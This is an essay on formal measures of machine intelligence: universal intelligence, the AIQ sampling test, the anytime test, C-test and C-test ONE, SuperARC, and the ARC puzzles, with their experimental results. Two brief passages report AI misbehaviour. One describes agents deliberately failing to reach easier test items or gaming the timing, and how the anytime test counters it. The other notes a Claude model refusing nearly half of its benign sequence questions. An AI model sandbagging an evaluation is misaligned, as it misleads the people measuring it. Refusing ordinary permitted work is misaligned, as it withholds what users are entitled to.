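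Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting prior knowledge, up to all of scientific knowledge, in front of the data. The combined string would be so long that the choice of machine would barely affect predictions of what follows. This works if someone fixes the machine before assembling the knowledge, but a person who already had the text could design a machine to predict any continuation they liked. The method is less reassuring for agents than for predictors, because past observations can't rule out an environment that matches every record so far but punishes some action nobody has yet tried.

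Basing the reference machine on human knowledge, for example by using a language model trained on human writing, would give each environment a definite weight. The score would also partly measure how well an agent handles environments that people find easy to describe. Someone would have to decide whose knowledge to include, and from what date. Legg and Hutter described their measure as "in no way anthropocentric", which would no longer be true with such a machine.

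A reference machine based on physics would be less narrow, since any agent in our universe has to deal with physics, while only some have had access to human culture. Hibbard accepts that some human influence is unavoidable, because our idea of intelligence comes from using our own minds in the physical world. Chollet's choice of tasks that matter to people is reasonable for comparing machines with people, but it means giving up on ranking every possible agent on a neutral scale.

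## What happens when universal intelligence is estimated by sampling programs?

Universal intelligence is a weighted sum over infinitely many environments, with weights that nobody can compute. Legg and Veness's 2011 test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), estimates this sum by placing an agent in environments defined by randomly generated programs and averaging the agent's rewards.

### Letting chance supply the weights

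The method uses the coin-tossing construction behind Solomonoff's prior, in which any particular program of l bits has a chance of 2^(−l) of coming up. The tester doesn't need to weight the results, because short programs already turn up more often than long ones:

AIQ(π) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here N is the number of programs and R₁ is the total reward that agent π earns in the first of them.

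The three environments from the earlier example, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, show why this works. Suppose that each has only one program and that all other programs give no reward. Among 10,000 random programs, about 1,250 would be the first environment, 312 the second and 10 the third. Agent A, whose rewards in them were 0.9, 0.2 and 0, would get a total reward of about 1,187, or an average of 0.119 per program, the same as the weighted sum.

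Sampling may not weight environments exactly as the original formula does, because several programs can compute the same environment. Two 10-bit programs for one environment give it a total chance of 2^(−9), while the original formula counts only the shortest program and gives it 2^(−10). Legg and Veness accept this difference because sampling spares them from searching for the shortest program. As a result, they know the length of one program that computes each sampled environment, but not how complex the environment is.

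### What the test changes

| In the definition | In AIQ | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Every computable environment | A finite sample, usually 10,000 programs | Nobody can run infinitely many environments |
| Any universal reference machine | BF, a language with eight symbols | Random symbols easily form valid programs in BF |
| Unlimited computing time | At most 1,000 steps per round | No algorithm can always tell a slow program from one that never finishes |
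| Total reward of at most 1, however long the interaction | A fixed number of rounds, with rewards from −100 to 100 | No algorithm can check in general whether a program respects the cap |
| No negative rewards | A random bit decides whether to reverse the sign of every reward | A random agent then scores zero |

A BF program moves along a tape of cells, each holding a small whole number. Its eight symbols change a cell, move to a neighbouring cell, read input, write output or repeat a block of code. In each round, the tester supplies the agent's actions as input and runs the program. The first number the program writes becomes the reward and the next becomes the observation. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so that environments can include chance.

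A program might read the agent's latest action and write it twice. If the possible numbers are 0 to 4, action 4 earns 100, action 2 earns nothing and action 0 loses 100. With the rewards' signs reversed, action 0 is the best choice. The agent has to discover which version it is in, and an agent that ignores its rewards averages zero over the two versions.

About 90% of programs stay within the limit of 1,000 steps, partly because the machine ends the round when a program tries to write more output than it needs to. Legg and Veness discard the rest, which raises the share of every remaining program by the same factor. But the discards are not random, and AIQ loses environments that are simple to describe but hard for an agent to do well in. For instance, the perfect Go opponent that searches every possible game could never choose a move in 1,000 steps. Legg and Veness saw no measurable effect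 when they raised the limit, but no practical limit would admit a program like that.

Without the cap on total reward, the tester again has to decide how far ahead agents should plan. Shrinking rewards by a constant factor each round would also keep the total finite, but it gives the least weight to the last rounds, when the agent has learned the most. Legg and Veness therefore count all rounds equally and stop after a fixed number, which the tester has to choose.

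### Six agents

Rewards vary so much between programs that a simple average converges slowly, and halving the error takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness use stratified sampling to reach an accurate estimate faster. This method divides the programs into groups and uses more runs on the groups with the most variable rewards. Suppose 40% of programs almost always give an agent the same reward, while rewards from the other 60% vary widely. The tester can estimate the first group's average from a few runs, use the remaining runs on the second group, and combine the two averages with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Legg and Veness grouped programs by length and by patterns of symbols, which made the test about four times as efficient.

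They also use common random numbers, which means testing two agents on the same programs, so neither can score higher just because its sample was easier.

The table lists the agents from lowest to highest score after 100,000 rounds.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks actions at random |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
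| Q(0) | Uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Uses Q-learning and also credits earlier actions that led to a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and trying out plans in it |

MC-AIXI is the program that learned tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man. According to Hutter, it combines a data compression method with a planning method that had done well in computer Go.

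Scores fell when the trials were shorter, since the agents had less time to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do as well in short trials and failed. So by this measure, whether MC-AIXI is more intelligent than simple Q-learning depends on the number of rounds the tester chooses.

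Legg and Veness expected the ranking they found in the long trials, and they say that an experiment can show only that a test behaves as expected, not that it is correct. It is also unsurprising that MC-AIXI came first, because its designers built it to approximate the agent with the highest possible score. The results do show that a sampled version of the measure can separate real learning programs. This was uncertain beforehand because most of the weight might have gone to trivial environments.

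The ranking also held under changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 possible numbers per cell instead of 5, or swapping the order of reward and observation. These are all small variations on BF, so they don't test for the reversals that Hibbard produced with specially designed machines. Legg and Veness call the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure, but they take some hope from BF being the first and only machine they tried.

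In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský repeated the experiment. His scores for Freq and the three Q-learning agents agreed well with the originals, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Changing the number of available actions had some effect, whereas Legg and Veness had reported no qualitative difference. He considered the test reliable but sensitive to its settings, and noted that the differences between agents were small, perhaps because the environments were not complex enough. A tester also has to search for good settings for each agent, which takes a lot of computing. In a review the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he nevertheless judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test.

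### How much of the sample is trivial?

A year before AIQ, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that plain sampling would not work. They estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight, so a sampler would draw them repeatedly. Excluding repeats would turn the sample into a list of environments in order of complexity.

In BF, the weight is less concentrated than that. Almost 40% of the programs that Legg and Veness drew had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more, because there are so many long programs, even though each is very unlikely. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, and thought many of those with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. A long program may still do something simple, so program length only suggests how complex the environments were.

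Complexity doesn't guarantee difficulty either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with a very complicated part that an agent reaches only through one particular sequence of n actions. With two actions to choose from at each step, a random agent misses it with probability 1 − 2^(−n). For n = 20, a random agent reaches it about once in a million attempts, so nearly every agent would find this complex environment simple.

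They therefore restrict the environments. An environment must be reward-sensitive, meaning that at every point the agent's choices can still change its reward within a set number of steps. This excludes environments that always give the same reward, and games such as checkers, where a player can reach a position in which every move loses. Environments must also be balanced, with rewards between −1 and 1 that average zero for a random agent. To measure complexity, they use a variant of Levin's Kt that counts the environment's longest response time instead of its total running time.

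### A test that adapts to the agent

A fixed set of environments suits only some agents, because environments that are too easy or too hard for a group of agents can't distinguish between them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime intelligence test addresses this by adjusting its difficulty to the agent, and it can be stopped at any time to give an estimate of the agent's intelligence.

The test begins with environments of complexity 1 and allows one microsecond for each. It then repeats the same steps:

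1. Choose an unused environment of about the current complexity.
2. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward.
3. Raise or lower the complexity by half the reward, as a proportion of its current level.
4. Increase the time by half.

If the current environment has a complexity of 10 and the agent averages 0.4, the next environment has a complexity of 12, or 8 if the agent averages −0.4. The final score is the mean of all the recorded averages.

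These rules also make cheating harder. An agent might fail on purpose to return to easy environments, but the complexity falls only in proportion to its losses, and the losses count towards its score. An agent could also act at random until its average happened to be positive and then do nothing. The test counters this by ignoring some of the agent's latest actions when the agent stops early. An agent that performs ten actions in the first half of the available time and none in the second gets credit only for the first five.

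The test starts with microseconds because it assumes nothing about the agent's speed, but this puts people at a large disadvantage. The time per environment grows by half at every step, so it takes about 36 environments to reach two seconds. A person who can do almost nothing in less time would average about zero in all of them. An hour is enough for only about 52 environments, so a person who earned 0.5 in each of the remaining 16 would score about 0.15, while a fast program that earned 0.5 throughout would score 0.5. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that speed matters less as the test gets longer. They are right, but it would take about 110 days before environments with more than two seconds made up half of those in the test.

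The test can start with longer times when testers know something about the agent, and the paper also defines a version that counts actions instead of seconds. It suggests using both versions. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the other is probably intelligent but slow.

### Twenty people against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave 20 people and Q-learning a simplified version of the test that had no time limits and did not adapt to the agent being tested. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

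Each test consisted of seven environments, with three to nine cells connected at random. Two objects, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively. The agent could see every cell but did not know which object was which, and had to learn to follow Good and avoid Evil. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80. The researchers expected a person to take about 20 minutes to complete all 350 steps. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have revealed which object to avoid.

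Q-learning averaged a reward of 0.259 per step and the people averaged 0.237, where random behaviour would average zero. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). With only 20 people, that doesn't prove the two performed equally well, but the published statistics imply that the true gap probably lay between a human lead of 0.05 and a Q-learning lead of 0.09. This rules out a large human advantage on this test.

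Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated each environment's complexity by compressing the movement pattern of Good and Evil with an ordinary compression program. More complex environments had lower rewards, with a correlation of −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning. So the estimate was related to difficulty to some extent, but the scores didn't reflect the large difference in intelligence that the researchers believed there was between people and Q-learning. They concluded that the test was probably not general enough.

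Some features of the experiment favoured Q-learning. The researchers chose its two settings from 400 combinations after trying each in 1,000 sessions on random environments, while people had no such preparation. However, the researchers doubted that longer tests would help people, because Q-learning needs many steps to learn and people already found some of the more complex patterns very difficult.

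Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, gave further reasons for the result. The environments were so small that Q-learning could partly succeed by storing every situation in a table. The exercises were independent, so people couldn't apply what they learned in one to the next. Good and Evil repeated their patterns without responding to the agent. Legg and Veness suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also objected that the test departed from universal intelligence, because it drew its environments from a small class instead of from programs for a universal machine.

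The objection limits what the experiment can show about Υ. Legg and Hutter had also expected that some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. On their view, a tie between people and Q-learning need not be a fault in the test. It is a fault only if we already know that people are more intelligent and require any good measure to rank them higher.

That requirement brings a human standard back into a measure meant to do without one, but it is hard to avoid. A test that can't distinguish people from a simple table of estimates would be of little use for tracking progress towards human-level AI. Tests with human content can have the same problem. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) notes that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as people on ordinary IQ tests.

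### Environments with other minds in them

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the choice of environments more than the choice of agents. They argued that the universal prior, which favours simple patterns, makes rich interaction impossible even in complex environments. People seem to do best where they can build on earlier knowledge, cooperate and respond to others, so a test without these opportunities could miss much of their ability.

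Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that some extremely complex computable environments could contain life, and even intelligent beings. The definition of universal intelligence includes these environments in principle, but the chance of drawing one at random is almost zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe don't even expect a random draw to produce checkers. A larger sample wouldn't help much, because the formula gives these environments almost no weight. If describing an environment takes 100 bits, a sampler that draws a billion programs a second would need about 40 trillion years, on average, to draw that description once.

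Animals on Earth live in very different conditions, where much of the complexity comes from other living things. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore suggest testing agents alone first, then putting agents of similar ability into the same environments to compete or cooperate. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page lists a follow-up proposal by the same group, the Darwin–Wallace distribution, intended as a more realistic basis for choosing environments. Such a test would be closer to the conditions in which human intelligence developed, but an environment's weight would depend on the agents in it as well as on the length of its shortest program.

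## Can test questions be built with a known complexity?

Legg and Veness knew the length of each program they sampled, but not how difficult the resulting environment was, since a game with a complicated description can be easy to win. The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, comes closer to measuring difficulty, because the answer to each question is in effect a program. The test taker sees the beginning of a series of letters and has to find the rule behind it in order to continue it, which tends to be harder when the rule is complicated.

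### Letter series with one right answer

Some psychologists define general intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. If they are right, the most complex questions are the hardest, and anyone who can measure complexity can use it to build a test. Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains the C-test this way and notes that Chaitin may have been the first to suggest such a test.

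The designers generated their series with programs for a minimal computer and searched possible programs for the shortest one. Because K is uncomputable, they rated each series by Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This search restricts the test to short programs.

Kt requires a stronger assumption about reference machines than K does. Legg and Hutter point out that the value of Kt is independent of the machine, up to a constant, only if universal machines can simulate each other in linear time. If one machine takes at most eight steps to simulate each step of another, switching to it adds at most three bits for time, plus the length of the translator. But if simulation squared the running time, the switch would add 20 bits for a program of 2^20 steps and 40 bits for one of 2^40 steps, so no constant would cover every program.

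A test question also needs a single right answer, but any continuation of a series fits some rule, as the polynomial that continued 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 shows. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado therefore required every series to be unquestionable, meaning that all programs that reproduce the visible letters and are nearly as short as the shortest one must agree on what comes next. The series a, b, c, a meets this requirement because every short program continues it with b. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because two rules of about equal length fit it. One prints the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, so the next letter is c. The other prints a once and every later letter twice, so the next letter is d.

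According to *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), people's performance in preliminary experiments correlated with both the Kt of the questions and the participants' IQ scores. The correlation with Kt is more interesting, because the designers set the difficulty without using any human results. The correlation with IQ is not very surprising, since many IQ tests also contain series questions.

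In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no formal definition of intelligence other than the C-test's that had produced a usable test. They also reported the criticism that the C-test is passive. Nothing the test-taker does changes what comes next, so the test can't measure exploration or planning.

### SuperARC

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC* (2026), also used sequences to test AI systems. In their main test, a language model sees a short sequence and has to supply a formula that reproduces it. They used 100 binary sequences and 90 sequences of integers, and sorted the correct answers into three types. A "print" answer quotes the sequence. An "ordinal" answer lists the positions of the 1s, which is little better than quoting. The third type uses any other rule. The score is

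φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of answers that use some other rule, ρ₂ the share of ordinal answers and ρ₃ the share of print answers. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the formulas are simple compared with the sequences they reproduce.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues base their complexity estimate on the method Vitányi criticised, which runs many small Turing machines and treats frequent outputs as simple. They divide longer strings into blocks, look up the complexity of each distinct block in a table and add the base-2 logarithm of the number of times the block occurs. If a string consists of one block with a complexity of 10 bits repeated eight times, its estimate is 10 + 3 = 13 bits. They acknowledge that the estimate depends on the block size and can miss patterns that cross block boundaries. At long range it behaves like Shannon's entropy, so it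 would miss the rule behind the digits of π, their example of structure that statistics can't detect.

None of the 28 language models scored above 0.042 out of 1 on the binary sequences. GPT-4.5 had the highest score by giving an ordinal answer every time. Six models quoted every sequence and scored 0.007 or 0.008. Fifteen others, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, got every sequence wrong and scored 0. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models copy patterns without abstracting from them, and that newer versions often do worse than older ones.

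The scores of 0 are hard to trust. Any of these models can copy a short string of 0s and 1s, and copying alone would have earned more than 0, so failure on all 100 sequences probably reflects the instructions or the marking more than the models' reasoning. Resampling the sequences barely changed the scores, but that shows only that the choice of sequences mattered little. The perfect score of 1 at the top of the ranking is not informative either, because Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assign it to AIXI, which nobody can run, and to their own estimation method, which they say excels "by design".

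Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed stock of mostly binary sequences, doesn't require them to be unquestionable, and treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. He isn't surprised that models mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence" under these conditions. That may be the best answer for a very short string. Kolmogorov thought his measure was meaningless for strings like 0110, and in an ordinary programming language, a program that quotes such a string is likely to be shorter than one that generates it from a rule.

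In the main test, a model only has to reproduce a sequence it can see, so the objection about unquestionability doesn't apply. It does apply to a separate experiment in which forecasting models had to predict the last digit of a binary sequence. On sequences with a hidden rule, the best model, Lag-Llama, was right 70% of the time, while two others barely reached the 50% expected from guessing.

SuperARC was published before Hernández-Orallo's objections, but it gives a reason for preferring binary sequences. Models scored much higher on integer sequences, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute to memorised formulas for familiar sequences. The disagreement is about how to handle prior knowledge. Chollet's formula would subtract whatever a model already knew, SuperARC is meant to use sequences about which models know nothing, and Hernández-Orallo makes that knowledge part of the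 reference machine.

### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo's new test, C-test ONE, appeared in October 2026. Designers of ordinary benchmarks judge a question's difficulty by how many people or AI systems solve it, so they can't rate a question that nobody has solved yet. In C-test ONE, the designer starts with a rule and therefore already knows the answer. Hernández-Orallo estimates how hard it is to infer the rule from its output, so he can rate a question before anyone solves it.

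A language model replaces the minimal computer of the original test. A prompt in ordinary language serves as the program, and the model's output is what the program prints. The rating of a question is

Kt(answer | visible terms) = min { code length of the prompt + log₂(tokens generated) }

The minimum is taken over the prompts that lead the model to continue the visible terms correctly. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and the count includes the tokens it writes while reasoning before the answer.

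Code length is a fairer measure of a prompt than the number of tokens, because a model assigns much higher probabilities to some words than to others. If all the tokens in a typical vocabulary of about 100,000 were equally likely, encoding each one would take about 17 bits, and a four-word prompt would take at least 68. After a list of chemical symbols, the hint "Periodic table of elements" takes only 18.1 bits. The Moscow guessing experiment relied on the same principle.

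If a model can continue a sequence without any hint, the prompt is empty and adds nothing to the rating, which is then just the logarithm of the running time. The odd numbers therefore get a rating close to zero, however many the question requires. The rating measures what a solver still has to supply after seeing the sequence. By Levin's argument, a blind search would need about 2^Kt steps to find that missing part.

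A language model isn't strictly a universal machine. Hernández-Orallo relies on proofs that a model generating text step by step can carry out any computation if its working text can grow without limit. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues note that real models don't meet this condition because their context windows are limited. In C-test ONE, the models that served as reference machines also had budgets of at most 12,000 tokens. The invariance theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that two such models will give similar ratings, and only experiments can show whether they do.

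### From a rule to a certified question

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, invents the rules. Each request specifies a theme, such as chess openings, and the number of facts to recall and operations to apply. Hernández-Orallo links the facts to crystallised intelligence, which psychologists define as the use of acquired knowledge, and the operations to fluid intelligence, or reasoning about new problems.

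One rule alternates between Michelin stars, the basic tastes and the days of the week, giving 1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday, 3 stars, salty, Wednesday, and so on. Each rule must pass three filters before it becomes a test question.

The first filter, validation, checks that the rule is clear. Gemini runs the rule three times in a fresh context, and at least two runs must give the same sequence. The whole check must succeed twice with the same result. Of 151 rules, 107 passed.

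The second filter is unquestionability. Gemini writes several versions of the rule, and the reference machine calculates the code length of each. With Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, the version of the Michelin rule with the shortest code takes 131.5 bits. The margin is 20.6 bits, the code length of the shortest phrase that adds an exception to a rule. A rival is therefore any rule of up to 152.1 bits that reproduces the visible terms and then continues differently.

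Gemini generates six rival rules at each length tested, and the software adds three crude ones, such as repeating the visible terms from the beginning. With five visible terms, that repetition takes only 138.9 bits, so the question fails. With 13 terms, the shortest rival takes 165 bits, and the question passes. Quoting the sequence takes more bits with every extra term, while the true rule takes the same number.

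This filter measures the complexity of rules on the reference machine without conditioning on the sequence. Otherwise, "repeat the text above" would have almost zero complexity, and every question would have a competing rule at every length. Of the 107 valid questions, 71 passed with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine.

The third filter, certification, provides the difficulty rating. Qwen3-14B is given the 13 terms and has to produce the next 20. Without a hint it failed. These terms include only four tastes, so after "bitter" it went back to "sweet". The hint "basic tastes" failed too, but "5 basic tastes" worked, because the number implies a fifth taste, umami. The question's rating is 41.8 bits, made up of 31.6 bits for that hint and 10.2 bits for the 1,184 tokens in the run. With Qwen3-14B, 51 questions passed this last filter.

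In the test, each model sees the same 13 terms and has three attempts to give the next five. An attempt succeeds only if all five are right. On the Michelin question, 14 of 36 attempts succeeded, and the most common mistake was writing "sweet" instead of "umami".

### Results for twelve models

Hernández-Orallo tested 12 models, from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, which did best. Success fell as the rating rose.

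| Rating under Qwen3-14B | Questions | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 bits | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 to 100 bits | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100 to 150 bits | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150 to 190 bits | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 bits | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between rating and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean a higher rating always went with a lower success rate. Hernández-Orallo also measures each model's ability in bits, as the rating at which it would succeed half the time. These abilities correlate well with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many other benchmarks.

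GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate drops below one third at about 190 bits, and the hardest certified question is rated at 380 bits. Between these ratings, Qwen3-14B can certify questions that the far stronger GPT-5.6 Sol mostly fails. One of them, rated at 303 bits, pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers. To get the n-th number, the rule multiplies n by the value of the n-th ball, squares the result, adds up its digits, adds n, reverses the digits and halves the number if it is even. For the fourth ball, brown, which is worth 4, the steps give 16, 256, 13, 17 and 71, so the term is "brown 71".

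After 60 terms, nearly all the models continued the colours correctly, but none of the 36 attempts got all the numbers right. Qwen3-14B succeeded only when it was given the complete original rule, which took 290.4 bits to encode. Without seeing the sequence, the same model needs 302.7 bits to encode the shortest full description, so the 60 visible terms save only about 12 bits. Across the certified questions, the less the visible terms shortened the encoding of the rule, the worse the models did.

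On another question, a model found only part of the rule. Two numbers start at 1 and 3. At each step, the output gives the chemical symbol of the element whose atomic number is the smaller number, and that number is then doubled. Counting past element 118 returns to the start of the periodic table. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the doubling and the return but treated the two numbers as one, and got all three attempts wrong. The question is rated at 201 bits, and only 6 of the 36 attempts were correct.

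The results support complexity in general as a predictor of difficulty, but they are weak evidence for Kt in particular. The code length of the visible terms, which is computed without the rule, has a correlation of −0.68 with success, and so does the number of characters in the original rule. With only 51 questions, the gap between −0.68 and Kt's −0.79 could be due to chance.

Running time adds almost nothing to the correlation, which is −0.78 without it. A budget of 12,000 tokens can add at most 13.6 bits to a rating, while prompts contribute up to 367 bits. Hernández-Orallo keeps the time term for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in longer tasks.

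Kt did better among the harder questions (those above 101 bits), where its correlation with the success of the six strongest models was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the original rule. A prompt's code length is also more practical than a character count, because it doesn't depend on how wordy Gemini was and its unit is the same in every batch of questions.

### How reliable are the ratings?

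Each rating is an upper bound, because there may be a working hint with fewer bits that Gemini didn't write or Qwen3-14B didn't try. For a sequence made from reversed month names, the successful hint was "Month names reversed", at 39.5 bits. "Months reversed" is 38.0 bits and would probably have worked, but Qwen3-14B never tried it.

That error is small, but others are larger. Two of the ten questions above 190 bits have high ratings mainly because their prompts spell out lists, such as the three little pigs' building materials and the days of the week. The six strongest models can recall these lists and answered the two questions correctly in 78% and 61% of attempts. The other eight questions are hard for nearly every model, so gaps in Qwen3-14B's knowledge don't explain all of the highest ratings.

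Ten questions are also too few to find a strong model's limit. GPT-5.6 Sol got 27% of its attempts at them right and solved two of the ten most of the time. The 95% interval for the share it can solve runs from 3% to 56%, so its true success rate above 190 bits could be well over one third. For four weaker models, which fail more of the certified questions, the intervals lie below one third.

Refusals also complicate the results for some Claude models. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts on the unquestionable questions, perhaps because the strange strings resembled attempts to get around its safety filters. Hernández-Orallo used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which answered about two fifths of the time, so the score doesn't reflect Fable alone. GPT-5.6 Sol answered every time, so refusals and cut-off replies can't explain its failures.

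The unquestionability filter depends on finding rival answers, and it missed some. One sequence begins "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb" and is meant to repeat those five words, but the models continued the nursery rhyme, as most people would. Hernández-Orallo found three certified questions with a simpler reading of this kind. Removing them strengthens the correlation to −0.84. He suggests letting the reference machine continue each sequence without help and treating its answer as a possible rival, which would probably have caught the nursery rhyme.

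A rating can also be too low, because a rule that applies a one-way function may take only a line to state even though nobody can infer it from its output. The filters exclude such rules here only because the reference machine can't carry them out without a computer. If the reference machine had access to a programming language, the rules would pass.

### Three reference machines

Hernández-Orallo repeated the process with two other small models, the weaker Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.

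| Reference machine | Unquestionable questions | Certified questions | Correlation of rating with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | −0.79 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | −0.53 |

A question's rating can change a lot from one model to another. The question about reversed months is rated 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under Qwen3-8B and 128 under Phi-4-reasoning, because Qwen3-14B needed only three words and the other two models needed the whole rule. The ten questions above 190 bits have no second rating, since only Qwen3-14B certified them. In some cases, the other models were given the full rule but ran out of tokens before they finished applying it.

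The ranking of the 12 tested models hardly changes, however. The rank correlations between the three versions are 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99. Abilities under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, much as a distance is a larger number in kilometres than in miles. The results are far more stable than universal intelligence was under Hibbard's specially designed machines, but this is a milder test, because all three reference machines learned largely from human text and Gemini wrote the candidate questions for all of them.

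The choice of machine does matter when one of the reference machines takes the test. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning both certified 28 of the questions. On these, each machine's own ratings predicted its successes and failures better than the other machine's ratings did, although the advantage was small for Phi-4-reasoning. Hernández-Orallo therefore excludes the reference machines from the ranking. He includes Gemini 3.6 Flash, which wrote and checked the questions, and found no clear sign that this helped it.

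Using a language model as the reference machine makes the choice of machine explicit, but it also brings in the culture of the model's training data. The questions are in English and draw mainly on Western culture, so someone who has never heard of Michelin stars would find some of them harder than their ratings suggest. Developers could build versions for other languages by changing the models that write and rate the questions. A stronger reference machine would also have more knowledge built in, so the same question could get a lower rating. Hernández-Orallo proposes a series of reference machines for different ranges of difficulty, but abilities measured with different machines would be comparable only if the machines' scales continued to differ by a constant factor.

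Building 100 valid questions, certifying them under three reference machines and testing the models would take about 130 hours on one modest graphics processor, and the Gemini calls would cost about $140. A new set can replace one that has leaked into training data, but Chollet distrusts generated tasks because a developer could train a system on the generator itself.

C-test ONE is as passive as the original C-test. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as the next step, rated by the complexity of the solution, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the description of the game. The rule of a sequence already supplies the answer, but a designer who starts with the rules of a game doesn't automatically have a winning strategy.

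## What do the ARC tests measure in place of Chollet's formula?

Hernández-Orallo gives every C-test question a rating in bits. Chollet gave no such ratings to the puzzles in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), although he published it in the same 2019 paper as his formula. He designed the puzzles to hold some terms of the formula roughly constant, so that nobody would have to calculate them.

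Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill each closed outline with red, or to slide every shape down until it touches another. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. Researchers now call this set ARC-AGI-1, because Chollet and his colleagues have since released ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games.

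### A substitute for each term

In Chollet's formula, a solved task contributes its generalization difficulty divided by the sum of the system's priors and experience, GD / (P + E).

| Term | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Share of puzzles solved exactly | Levels finished |
| Priors, P | A written list of assumed knowledge | A similar list |
| Experience, E | About three examples per puzzle | Number of actions taken |
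| Generalization difficulty, GD | No measurement; hidden, hand-made puzzles | No measurement; hidden, hand-made games |

The list of priors comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what infants understand from birth or soon after. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, gives a version of the list in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This version covers the persistence of objects, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. It excludes letters, numerals and cultural conventions, such as green for "go".

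The list describes what a puzzle requires, while P describes what a particular system has. For people the two may be close. A language model starts with vastly more, and the test is fair to it only if the extra knowledge doesn't help with the puzzles. In the earlier comparison, system A scored far above system B under Chollet's formula because B started with most of the solution, but both would get the same mark for solving an ARC puzzle.

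ARC gives every test taker the same three examples of each puzzle, so it fixes the experience available but doesn't record how much of it a system uses. This experience starts only when the puzzle appears. Whatever a model learned in training belongs to its initial state, so Chollet's scheme includes it in P, the system's prior knowledge.

### Are the puzzles hard in Chollet's sense?

Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had not quantified how much generalization his puzzles require. Instead, he made the puzzles by hand, because a developer could train a system on a program that generates them, and he kept one set hidden so that no developer could build in the answers.

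GD might not be high even if someone could calculate it. Suppose a single puzzle is the task and its three examples are the training. A well-made puzzle has one sensible rule, which also gives the answer for the new grid. If that rule is the shortest program that fits the examples, the training solution is already the full solution and GD is close to 0, as it was for the series 2, 4, 6, 8. A program that stores the example outputs is unlikely to be shorter unless the grids are small, because a full-sized grid in ten colours can take about 3,000 bits to write out.

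One could instead treat the whole benchmark as the task, with each puzzle as one situation in it. The shortest program that answers all the public puzzles might be a list of their rules, which would fail on every hidden puzzle, so GD would be large. But with enough public puzzles, a program that searches for the simplest rule fitting the examples could be shorter than the list. It would also solve many hidden puzzles, so GD would be small. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Much of ARC's difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding a short rule quickly, and Chollet's formula leaves out the search time that Levin's Kt would count.

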